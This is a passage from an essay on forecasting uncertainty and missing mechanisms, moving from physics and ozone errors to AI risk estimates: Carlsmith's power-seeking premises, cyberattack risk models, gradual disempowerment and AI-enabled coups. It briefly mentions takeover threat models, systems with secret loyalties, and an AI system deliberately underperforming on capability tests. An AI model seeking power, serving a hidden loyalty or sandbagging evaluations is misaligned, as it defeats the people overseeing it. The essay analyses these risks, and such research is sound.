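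In the comparisons between laboratories, several teams measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. These teams disagreed the most, perhaps because they had no earlier result to aim for.

Some measurements went wrong because of a process nobody had thought of. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider, physicists measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson without knowing that the local railway affected their results. Current leaking from the electric line flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnetic field. At the US standards institute, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives.

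Bailey warns that the miss rates may be too low. The study compares measurements with each other, not with the true values, and laboratories that share a method can agree and all be wrong. Physics measurements published around the same time agree better than those published years apart, which suggests that the researchers shared expectations or methods.

*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) examined the US government's energy projections for 18 quantities, including oil prices and electricity sales. Each yearly edition has a main projection and several alternative scenarios. In the editions from 2003 to 2014, the band between the highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of the actual values on average. The government assigns no probability to these scenarios, so the band had no stated coverage to meet, but anyone who treated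 it as a likely range would usually have been wrong.

People asked directly for a range also tend to make it too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite experiments in which 20 to 45% of the true values fell outside ranges that were supposed to contain 98% of them. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. Weather forecasters, who get frequent feedback, do much better. A contributor to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) doubts that any mathematical correction for overconfidence will work consistently, but thinks that some ways of questioning people might help a lot.

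### Four ways to widen an interval

The simplest approach is to widen the range of each parameter or multiply the final interval by an inflation factor. Shlyakhter recommends applying the factor only after a standard analysis, so that others can easily remove it. Risk assessors sometimes set every input to a pessimistic value instead. In Shlyakhter's example of children who swallow soil containing benzene, this gave about the same upper limit on cancer risk as a correction based on past errors in physics, but only by coincidence.

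A multiplier widens the bell curve without changing its shape. In particle physics, a multiplier of 1.9 would give 95% intervals about the right coverage. But the wider curve would still put the chance of a disagreement above 10 units at less than one in a million, whereas Bailey found such disagreements in 0.4% of pairs. The multiplier that corrects 95% intervals is therefore much too small for extreme errors, which matter most in risk forecasts.

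Forecasters can deal with this by using a distribution with *heavier tails*, in which the probability of an error falls more slowly as the error gets larger. Shlyakhter assumes that the true standard deviation is larger than the stated one by a factor that varies from case to case. A number u determines how much it varies. For errors of at least three standard deviations, and u of at least 1, the result is approximately:

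P(error larger than x standard deviations) ≈ e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

The laboratory measurements fit u = 1. A 95% interval then extends 3.8 standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96, so the inflation factor is about 1.9. The population and energy projections require u to be about 3, which extends the interval to about 8 standard deviations on each side, for an inflation factor of about 4.

Bailey found even heavier tails. In nuclear physics, 3.3% of pairs disagree by more than 5 units and 0.9% by more than 10, so disagreements twice as large are only about four times as rare. Bailey's explanation is that researchers look for hidden errors by repeating a measurement under different conditions, and investigate when the results disagree by more than expected. This catches most large errors. But the repeated measurements usually share people, equipment and theory, so few of the checks are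 truly independent, and a large error occasionally goes undetected. If this is right, forecasters can estimate how often large unknown errors occur without knowing what causes them.

Shlyakhter's factors have a limitation that matters a great deal for missing mechanisms. To keep major mistakes out of the data, Shlyakhter excluded every case with an error of ten standard deviations or more. Only 114 of the 164 countries in the population data remained. A missing mechanism can easily cause an error that large. The 30% ozone loss over Antarctica was about 12 standard deviations from the average of the screened Monte Carlo runs, so the rule would have excluded the ozone hole. (The comparison is rough, because the runs estimated a global loss.)

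A third method adds a term for the model's own error, which statisticians call *model discrepancy*:

reality = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

Analysts usually estimate the discrepancy by comparing the model's output with past observations, then make an assumption about how it will change. For example, the sea-level models behind the IPCC's 2007 report produced only two-thirds of the rise measured for 1961–2003, a shortfall of 0.6 millimeters a year. A constant shortfall would add 6 centimeters over a century, but if the models always produce two-thirds of the real rise, a projection of 50 centimeters should be 25 centimeters higher. The average shortfall is consistent with both assumptions. The method helps even less when a model already matches the observations, as the screened ozone runs did by design, because the estimated discrepancy is then close to zero.

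Forecasters can also build intervals from past errors instead of using the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. They group the errors of earlier forecasts by how far ahead each forecast was made, then put the same spread around the new forecast. The "cone of uncertainty" on hurricane maps comes from this method. Kaack and colleagues tried three versions of it on the energy projections, and a fourth method based on how much each quantity had varied historically. They set the widths using the record up to 2002 and tested them on later years, with a score that is better when the forecast has high probability close to the actual value.

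A normal distribution with the same standard deviation as past errors performed best for nine of the 18 quantities and beat the government's scenarios for nearly all of them. But when Kaack and colleagues shifted the projections to correct for the direction of past errors, most became less accurate. Past errors were a reasonable guide to how far off the next projection might be, but not to whether it would be too high or too low.

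### How wide would the ozone forecast have had to be?

One model in the 1985 assessment gave a range of 2 to 3% for ozone loss at the pole. The largest loss measured over Antarctica by that year was 30%, about 12 times the middle of that range.

We can estimate how much widening this would have required from the parameter uncertainty in the same assessment. Johnston and colleagues raised and lowered the rate of each of nine reactions between gases by one standard deviation and recorded how much the predicted ozone loss changed. Combining the nine effects gave a one-standard-deviation factor of 1.84. The predicted loss in their scenario was 7.8%, so the range ran from 4.2% (7.8 / 1.84) to 14.4% (7.8 × 1.84).

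The 1985 range was already much wider than earlier estimates. A 1979 analysis by the US National Research Council covered 20 reactions but left out uncertainty about how their rates change with temperature. Its factor for two standard deviations was 1.72, which is smaller than the 1985 factor for one standard deviation. The 1985 factor seems reasonable for the known chemistry, since *Monte Carlo analysis of uncertainty propagation in a stratospheric model* gives one-standard-deviation factors of 1.69 and 1.80 from 2,000 runs that varied 55 reaction rates.

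Four standard deviations, each a factor of 1.84, multiply to about 11.5, so an underestimate by a factor of 12 is slightly more than four standard deviations. If the logarithm of the ozone loss follows a normal distribution, an underestimate that large has a probability of about one in 40,000. With Shlyakhter's heavier tails, the probability is about 2% when u is 1 and 11% when u is 3. Forecasters who had used the historical record of errors would have been much less surprised by the size of the loss.

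An interval this wide would have been almost useless. Applying the factor of 12 to the global forecast of a 7% loss gives a range from 0.6%, which would hardly matter to anyone, to 84%, which would be a global catastrophe. If u is 3, a 95% interval extends about eight steps, a factor of roughly 140, and its upper end is a loss of several times all the ozone in the atmosphere.

The calculation is only illustrative, because the factor of 1.84 came from a global, one-dimensional model in a scenario with extra methane and nitrous oxide and may not describe errors for one continent in one season. A range of 0.6 to 84% would also not have given anyone a reason to look at Antarctica in spring. The hole covered only a small part of the globe, so the global forecast's interval could have been accurate even while the hole was opening.

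Widening the forecast by stretching its parameters would also have misrepresented what chemists knew. For one of the nine reactions, between chlorine monoxide and a free oxygen atom, the rate had a one-standard-deviation uncertainty factor of 1.43. To make the forecast range four times as wide on a logarithmic scale, Johnston and colleagues would have had to raise this factor to about 4.2 (1.43⁴) and increase the other eight in the same way. The screening would probably have removed many of the resulting runs because they contradicted atmospheric measurements. The reactions on polar clouds would still have contributed nothing to the range, because the model didn't contain them.

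### Forecasts of whether an event happens

Ozone loss is a quantity, so a wide enough interval will always contain the true value. Many AI risk forecasts instead give the probability of an event, such as a catastrophe before a certain year. The catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so nobody can observe the true probability to check whether the interval contained it.

Suppose a disaster requires three steps in a row. A forecaster's average estimates of their probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The estimated risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%.

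Now suppose that the forecaster becomes much less certain. The first probability could be 0.1 or 0.9, the second 0.1 or 0.7, and the third 0.05 or 0.45, with both values equally likely in each case. The averages are the same as before. The eight possible combinations give these risks:

0.05%, 0.35%, 0.45%, 0.45%, 3.15%, 3.15%, 4.05%, 28.35%

As long as the forecaster's doubts about the three steps are independent, widening the ranges around the steps' average probabilities leaves the overall risk at exactly 5%.

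If the doubts are related, wider ranges do change the result. Suppose a single unknown, such as how hard advanced AI systems are to control, makes all three probabilities either high or low together. The risk is then either 28.35% or 0.05%, and the average is about 14%. A forecaster who treats related doubts as independent can therefore badly underestimate the risk even if no mechanism is missing.

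Suppose instead that the three doubts are independent but the forecaster has overlooked a separate route to the same disaster, with a 3% chance. The total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97), or about 8%. Widening the intervals around the three known steps can't produce this increase, because the new route doesn't pass through any of them. The forecaster might report 5% with an interval of 1 to 15%, which contains the correct figure. But if a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk is above 6%, an official who relies on the central estimate will wrongly decide against it. Overlooking a safeguard would cause the opposite error. If the safeguard prevented 40% of these disasters, the risk would be 3% instead of 5%. The interval would again contain the correct figure, but the official couldn't tell from the interval which figure was correct.

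Widening an interval can also accidentally make the risk look larger or smaller, depending on whether the forecaster holds the median (the middle value) or the average fixed. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk could easily be three times higher or lower than the central estimate, and represents this with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the median stays at 5%, the average rises to about 9%. If the average stays at 5%, the median falls to about 2.7%.

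### The "Dissolving AI Risk" argument

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay that Bates posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow, argued that taking parameter uncertainty seriously lowers the typical estimate of AI risk. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organization, that used 7% and 35% as error bars for the risk. The essay's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and it concluded that the risk was more likely than not below 3%.

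The eight combinations above show how this can happen. Their average is 5%, but seven of the eight risks are below 5%, and the median is 1.8%. Most of the risks are low because a single improbable step makes the product small. Bates therefore thinks that averages are misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and recommends putting more resources into finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

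Readers who commented on *Dissolving AI Risk* disagreed about which kind of average to use. A *geometric mean* multiplies n values together and takes the nth root, so one high value has much less influence on it than on an ordinary average. The geometric mean of the eight risks is about 1.2%. One commenter asked whether any meaning of probability justifies averaging over possible worlds in this way. Another thought the geometric mean of the odds was a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, though with several exceptions.

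The choice between the ordinary average and the geometric mean depends on what the eight numbers represent. If they are the risks in different possible states of the world, the ordinary average is the right one for a decision. Someone who must decide on a precaution before knowing which world is real faces a 5% chance of disaster, and about 70% of that comes from the one combination with a risk of 28%. If the numbers are the opinions of eight forecasters, the case for the geometric mean is stronger. Bates's recommendation to find out which world we are in is sensible in either case, but it doesn't justify using the typical risk as the total risk.

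Another objection was that the essay took the model's structure as given. Bates acknowledged that it did so implicitly, and warned that its results held only under quite specific structural assumptions. One reader thought that allowing for structural uncertainty would probably raise the estimate substantially.

Adding the overlooked 3% route from the earlier example to all eight combinations raises the average risk from 5% to about 8% and more than doubles the median, from 1.8% to about 4.7%. Even the lowest of the eight risks is now just above 3%, so the conclusion that the risk is probably below 3% no longer holds. The product of several uncertain probabilities can easily be close to zero, but the total risk can't be lower than the risk from a separate route.

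This result assumes that the overlooked route has the same probability in every possible world. If it has a 30% chance in one world out of ten and no chance in the rest, the average risk is still about 8%, but most worlds look as safe as before. Bates's conclusion about the typical world could then still hold, even though the estimate of total risk would be too low.

### When wider intervals work

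Widening the intervals works well when a model leaves out many small influences. Suppose it omits 100 independent influences, each of which typically shifts the result by about 1%. They partly cancel, so together they typically shift it by about 10% (√100 = 10). If earlier forecasts omitted similar influences, forecasters can use the spread of those forecasts' errors to set about the right width, without identifying any of the causes. A single process that does almost nothing until it passes a threshold is much harder to allow for in this way, because it barely affects the errors made before then.

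The method also requires a continuous quantity and a long record of comparable forecasts. Hurricane tracks meet both requirements. Energy projections nearly meet them, although Kaack and colleagues had only about 30 yearly editions and warn that changes in technology, markets and regulations can make old errors a poor guide to new ones. US electricity sales, for example, had almost stopped growing by the 2010s, and assuming that sales would stay the same was more accurate than the official projection. Even so, intervals based on past errors were better than the scenarios, so the method can still work when the system changes somewhat.

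Forecasters without such a record have to choose one from another field, and Shlyakhter recommends the data set that most closely resembles the problem. It is unclear whether a forecast of AI catastrophe is more like the physics measurements, with an inflation factor of about 1.9, or the population and energy projections, with a factor of about 4. Both records consist of quantities, and neither contains the errors of ten standard deviations or more that a missing mechanism can produce.

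A wider interval may still be useful if it persuades people to do more research. Hammitt and Shlyakhter illustrate this with a project whose payoff is 1 − θ, where θ is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between −s and s. Doing nothing pays zero. If s is 1, the project never loses money, so learning θ in advance is worth nothing. If s is really 3, the project sometimes loses money, and learning θ in advance is worth a third of the project's expected payoff. An overconfident planner who believes that s is 1 will therefore see no reason to investigate. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also give an example in which overconfidence makes research look too valuable, but they expect that in many risk problems it makes research look less valuable than it is.

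The width of an interval doesn't determine which research to do. In 1985, a wider range for ozone loss could equally have justified more laboratory work on the nine gas reactions or work on surface reactions. Johnston and colleagues did call for definitive experiments on surface reactions, but in their written discussion of the chemistry missing from the models.

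## What do AI risk forecasts include, and what do they leave out?

AI risk forecasts mostly cover routes to harm that someone could already describe step by step. They tend to leave out slow social changes and the ways people would defend themselves, and some leave out whole branches of a route they describe. How much a forecast can include depends a good deal on its design.

### Six premises and a 5% estimate

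The best-known early estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith released in 2021. He split one route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
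| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

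In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Because the estimate is a product of probabilities, modest changes to the premises can raise it this much. For example, raising the two 40% premises to 57% would double it.

The estimate is the probability of a catastrophe from AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions. It was never meant to cover other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Bates's essay "Dissolving AI Risk" takes its structure from the same premises, so it has the same limits.

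### Does multiplying the stages understate the risk?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, which he calls the *multiple stage fallacy*. His example is a forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which multiply to about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

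One success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. But the method could produce too low an estimate. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later stages should get higher probabilities. If the six probabilities were 50, 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90%, the product would be about 13%. Yudkowsky also thinks people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100% and forget about routes that avoid some of the stages.

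Nate Soares, of the same institute, developed the point about routes in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), arguing that advanced AI could end in disaster in many separate ways, while a good outcome requires several things to go right together. On this view, forecasters should multiply the probabilities of the conditions for survival. If survival requires six things and each has a 65% chance, the chance of survival is under 8%.

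That calculation has the same weakness in reverse. Multiplying the conditions for survival can easily overstate the danger, because a world that meets the first few is probably more competent than expected, and so more likely to meet the rest. The probability that six things all happen is exactly the product of their probabilities if each probability assumes that the earlier things happened. A list of premises also shows readers where they disagree with the forecaster, which a single overall guess doesn't.

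The dispute therefore combines two possible problems. Carlsmith may have given a premise too low a probability because he didn't fully take the earlier ones into account, and he may have missed mechanisms that bypass a premise altogether. Many of Soares's routes are probably not missing, because Carlsmith's premises are broad. The fourth, for example, covers any way in which AI systems might do enormous damage by seeking power.

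Some routes to catastrophe bypass a premise. For example, a careless company could build a dangerous system even if the third premise is false and safe systems aren't much harder to build than dangerous ones. By Carlsmith's numbers, there is about a 31% chance that the first two premises are true and the third is false. If catastrophe still had a 5% chance in that case, it would add about 1.6 percentage points to the total. Multiplying the premises' probabilities leaves this out because it counts only the case in which every premise is true.

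### Building a cyberattack model in six steps

Carlsmith relied on his own judgment about very large questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks narrower scenarios into parts that specialists can estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals steal a company's files, encrypt the originals and demand money.

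The first step is to choose scenarios. The team combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possibilities in the methodology paper's example. It then kept a few, favoring realistic attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help with.

In the second step, the team divided each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing smaller steps, such as getting into the network and moving between its computers. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

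The third step is to estimate the risk without AI. For the ransomware scenario, multiplying the best guesses gives:

10 criminal groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The scenario covers only about ten criminal groups. The team started from about 700 criminal partners of ransomware suppliers and assumed that 200 were groups of about ten people. It kept the 40% of these that attack companies of the right size, then the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and then the 29% of the remainder that break in through a software vulnerability. As a check, the team scaled up the groups' ransom income to the whole trade and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims reportedly paid in 2024. This makes the baseline more believable, but it doesn't test the part of the model that deals with AI.

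The fourth step is to choose measurements of what AI systems can do. The team used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 vulnerabilities from real software. In the fifth step, experts suppose that a task from one of these benchmarks is the hardest an AI system can reliably do. They estimate, for example, how often criminals with that system would get into a network. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

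The last step combines the answers. The team fits a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve confined between 0 and 1, to each probability. Quantities such as the number of groups get a related curve called a PERT distribution, whose average is

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. With limits of 1 and 45 groups and a most likely value of 10, the average is about 14. A Monte Carlo simulation, the method the ozone modelers used, then calculates the yearly loss 100,000 times. Each run uses one expert's estimates, so an unusually pessimistic expert stays pessimistic throughout.

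With the AI systems of late 2025, the most likely loss from this one scenario was about $103 million a year, with a 90% interval from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For a system that could do the hardest tasks the team used from both benchmarks, the most likely loss was about $196 million, with an interval from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million figure isn't comparable with the $102 million baseline, because the baseline was calculated by multiplying best guesses together, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. AI systems standing in for experts produced these results, and human experts expected AI to increase the risk much more.

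### What a factor of 200 leaves out

The top of the first interval is about 200 times the bottom, but the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty "within the bounds of the model", as Murray and colleagues explain. The simulation can't add another way into the network or another type of criminal.

The model's formulas have a place for such things. If any of several methods is enough to complete a step, the chance that at least one works is:

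P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If two methods have a 30% and a 20% chance of success, the combined chance is 44%. Modelers can multiply in one more factor, called a *leak*, for methods they haven't listed. A 10% leak would raise the result to about 50%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak matters and that they haven't included every path to success, but they set the leak to zero for simplicity. Any value for such a catch-all is hard to justify, including zero, but readers are less likely to notice a zero.

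Breaking a scenario into finer steps can make a forecast leave out more. Someone who estimates how often a government's hackers get into a network can draw on experience of all the ways they have done it. If the modeler lists those ways separately, the forecast leaves out any that aren't on the list. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when they think that naming the methods would add more error than it removes. This gives modelers a reason to leave some steps broad, which makes it more useful than a general warning about multiple stages.

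Expert review may not catch the omissions. In one test, a team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model and invented reasons for the false values. A cybersecurity specialist, who knew that some values might be false, questioned all three. He thought an 85% chance of running malicious code was probably a little high and suggested 60%; the original figure was 50%. He also doubted that criminals would succeed in collecting files only 25% of the time; the original figure was 90%. This is encouraging but limited evidence that a reviewer can spot a bad number. It would be worth repeating the test with a route deleted, because a reviewer would then have no number to question.

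AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the team had included only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, so the seven increases are poor evidence about cyberattacks in general. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by governments and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought current AI would hinder the attackers and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

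A new type of attack is harder still to include. The cyber report gives the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If there are currently no such attacks, multiplying their number by any increase from AI still gives zero, so the modeler has to invent an absolute number. Murray and colleagues say that wholly novel threats would need a different approach. They prefer familiar scenarios because they think novel ones are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That seems reasonable for ordinary crime over one year, but it is much less convincing for rare catastrophes, where a single new method could account for most of the expected harm, or for forecasts that run for decades.

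### Missing defenders and safeguards

Some omissions raise the estimates. The cyber models assume that criminals have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, although developers train systems to refuse harmful requests and try to block misuse. Murray and colleagues left out these safeguards because determined attackers could still get around them in 2025. They suggest that later versions could multiply the estimates by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

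The models also leave out how defenders would react. Companies might respond to more attacks by fixing vulnerabilities faster or by using AI to look for intruders. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders, which is a fair reason for ignoring these reactions in a one-year estimate. Over a longer period, assuming that attackers improve but defenders don't would probably overstate the losses.

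Attackers also react to defenders. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now it increasingly steals data without encrypting it. A model of the older method could become less accurate even if all its numbers were right when it was built.

### Networks that cannot contain a loop

AI companies often set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise extra precautions if a system crosses one. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and others argue that these thresholds should depend on the probability of harm. They propose calculating it with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values its direct causes can take. For example, an AI system's ability to act alone might affect how easily criminals can scale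 up an attack, which might affect whether the overall risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

Murray and colleagues' cyber models are also Bayesian networks, but they follow particular attacks step by step. Jackson and Raman propose a broader network that includes defenses and the circumstances in which people use the AI system. Adding new evidence, such as a test result, updates the probabilities of everything connected to that evidence. Forecasters can also use the network to work backward from an outcome to its likely causes.

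Updating can't add a variable that the designers forgot, just as it can't add a hypothesis to a fixed list. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* acknowledges that people would have to review the network's structure regularly as well as its numbers. It recommends checking, among other things, whether important variables are missing.

A standard Bayesian network also can't directly represent a feedback loop, as Jackson and colleagues note in their paper on open problems. Its arrows can't form a cycle, because the calculation requires every variable to have causes that don't depend on it. The network therefore can't directly show how attacks lead to better defenses, which in turn change the attacks.

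Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 6% succeed. AI then doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, so successful attacks rise from 60 to 160. If the losses prompt companies to improve their security and the success rate drops to 4%, there will be 80. If instead the ransoms pay for 50% more attempts and the success rate stays at 8%, there will be 240. A network without this feedback loop gives 160 in both cases.

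Modelers can represent a feedback loop by making a separate copy of each variable for each period. Attacks in January then affect defenses in February, which affect attacks in March. This requires estimating many more numbers, in a field with little data. Even without the copies, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Modelers therefore often knowingly leave the loop out, because including it would mean making more guesses.

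### Searching for hazards systematically

The designs above start with a route someone has already chosen. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to make that choice less arbitrary in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a classification of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the actions available to it, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider how these might combine, and whether harm could come from what the system does badly as well as from what it does well.

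The assessors then trace routes forward from features of the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could make them possible. Working backward may reveal a route that nobody would have found by looking at the system alone. The assessors put each risk into a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability, and they record their assumptions.

This method is a good way to find known omissions, and it might reveal a mechanism that no one had described. But the search can only be as complete as its categories, and there is no way to check those against a full list of AI hazards. Murray and colleagues also worry that the method may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Assessors then have to choose which to model in detail, and may still leave a route they have found out of the forecast.

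The length of a risk catalogue isn't a good measure of its completeness. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects many risks from many sources, but its entries overlap. Fifty descriptions of AI-assisted fraud might add less to a forecast than one new description of how a government could lose control of its army.

### Are the current estimates lower bounds?

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop at which 22 experts in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modeling discussed these methods. One conclusion was that many current estimates may be lower bounds. If analysts model only some of the ways AI could cause harm, their results will add up to less than the total risk. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Even in cybersecurity, which has detailed catalogues of attacks, coverage is incomplete.

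The workshop paper concludes that such estimates are better for comparing precautions than for deciding whether a system is safe. An incomplete model can show which step in an attack is easiest to block. But checking a system against a safety threshold requires an estimate of how high the total risk might be, and a lower bound doesn't provide one.

This is mostly right, but the actual numbers are neither a lower nor an upper bound. An incomplete list of scenarios gives a lower bound only if the estimate for each scenario is accurate or too low. The cyber models cover few scenarios, which could make their estimates too low, but they also leave out defenders' reactions and the AI systems' own safeguards, which could make the estimates too high. Jackson and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that ignoring such interactions can lead to errors in either direction.

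An incomplete model can also rank precautions in the wrong order. Suppose the risk from the modeled routes is 4%, and unmodeled routes add another 3%. One precaution removes 40% of the modeled risk and none of the rest. Another removes 30% of both. In the model, the first looks better because it lowers the risk by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the second. Counting all routes, the second lowers it by 2.1 points and the first still by only 1.6. Incomplete models will tend to favor precautions aimed at the routes they contain over general ones, such as being able to recover quickly from any attack.

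An error in measuring AI systems could also affect every scenario at once. The cyber models rely on benchmark scores being accurate. If testers fail to bring out a system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs below them, all nine estimates will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such an error would matter more than any other number in a model that included it.

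### Two pathways set out in 2025

Researchers are still identifying new ways AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people's interests, and people will have less power to object. These changes could reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on human workers could use their wealth to influence laws and culture.

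*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. AI systems that replaced them might obey the head of a government or a company. Someone could also build secret loyalties into systems that others later use, or keep the most powerful systems for a few insiders.

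Carlsmith's 5% covers neither pathway. In a coup of this kind, AI systems may do exactly what their controllers want, so the premise about unintended power-seeking can be false. In gradual disempowerment, no system has to seek power. Carlsmith's calculation was about a different kind of catastrophe, so leaving these pathways out was not an error, but it is a mistake to quote the 5% as the total risk from AI.

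The scenario method excludes gradual disempowerment by design. Murray and colleagues say they don't claim it works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labor market disruption, which is close to where gradual disempowerment begins. Gradual disempowerment has no attacker, target or moment of success, so it doesn't fit the model's structure, and the feedback between wealth and political influence doesn't fit a standard Bayesian network. A coup is easier to include because it has an attacker and a target, and there have been enough ordinary coups to provide a baseline. However, none of the nine cyber scenarios covers a coup, and they measure harm only in dollars.

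Both pathways had probably been thought of, at least in outline, when Carlsmith left them out. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already described people gradually losing influence over a world run by AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. The fear that automated armies would free rulers from relying on soldiers also predates 2025. The 2025 papers explain the mechanisms in much more detail, which makes them easier to model. But because the papers probably develop ideas that were already known, they are only moderate evidence that other important pathways remain undiscovered.

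Adding these pathways to an old estimate isn't simple either. Suppose a forecaster gives AI-enabled coups a 4% chance, but half of that probability lies in futures where AI systems would have seized power anyway. The old estimate already counts those futures, so the total rises by only two percentage points. The new papers may also prompt precautions that make the pathways less likely, such as rules against giving one person sole control of a powerful system.

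Some forecasts don't need to list pathways because they ask only about the outcome, such as whether AI will cause humanity to lose control of its future by 2100. That question covers coups and gradual disempowerment, even if no one has described them. But a forecaster who answers 5% may have considered only AI systems that seize power, and readers can't tell this from the number.

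## Have AI forecasts already failed because a mechanism was missing?

AI forecasters have made several large mistakes since 2021, mostly by expecting too little progress. A missing mechanism explains only some of these mistakes. More often, forecasters considered the right processes but underestimated their speed. The clearest example of a missing mechanism is probably any forecast based only on the computation used to train a system, because it left out what the system could gain by working longer on a problem.

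### What counts as a missing mechanism

A failed forecast counts as a case of a missing mechanism only if the forecaster's reasoning left out the process that caused the miss. If the forecaster described the process but misjudged its speed or size, the miss doesn't count. Applying this test requires reasoning written down before the outcome, because a predicted date or score doesn't show which processes the forecaster considered.

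Small errors in a growth rate compound into large misses, so the size of a miss doesn't show whether a mechanism was missing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a system can do by how long a human expert would need. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the length by about 37 and the faster one by about 276. If the faster rate held, a forecast based on the slower one would be too low by a factor of about seven. Still, something must have shortened the doubling time, and the forecaster may have left it out of the model.

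Hindsight also makes it easy to misjudge what people knew. The online essay *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* recalls that early discussions of AI risk focused on whether a dangerous system could escape from an isolated computer. It suggests nobody had pointed out that companies would simply connect increasingly capable systems to the internet because it was profitable. Kaj Sotala replied that he had discussed these incentives in a 2015 paper and a 2018 book chapter. Another reader had bought the book but never noticed the chapter. The omitted mechanism had already been described in print, but some people who followed the subject closely had effectively not thought of it.

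### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants worked alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

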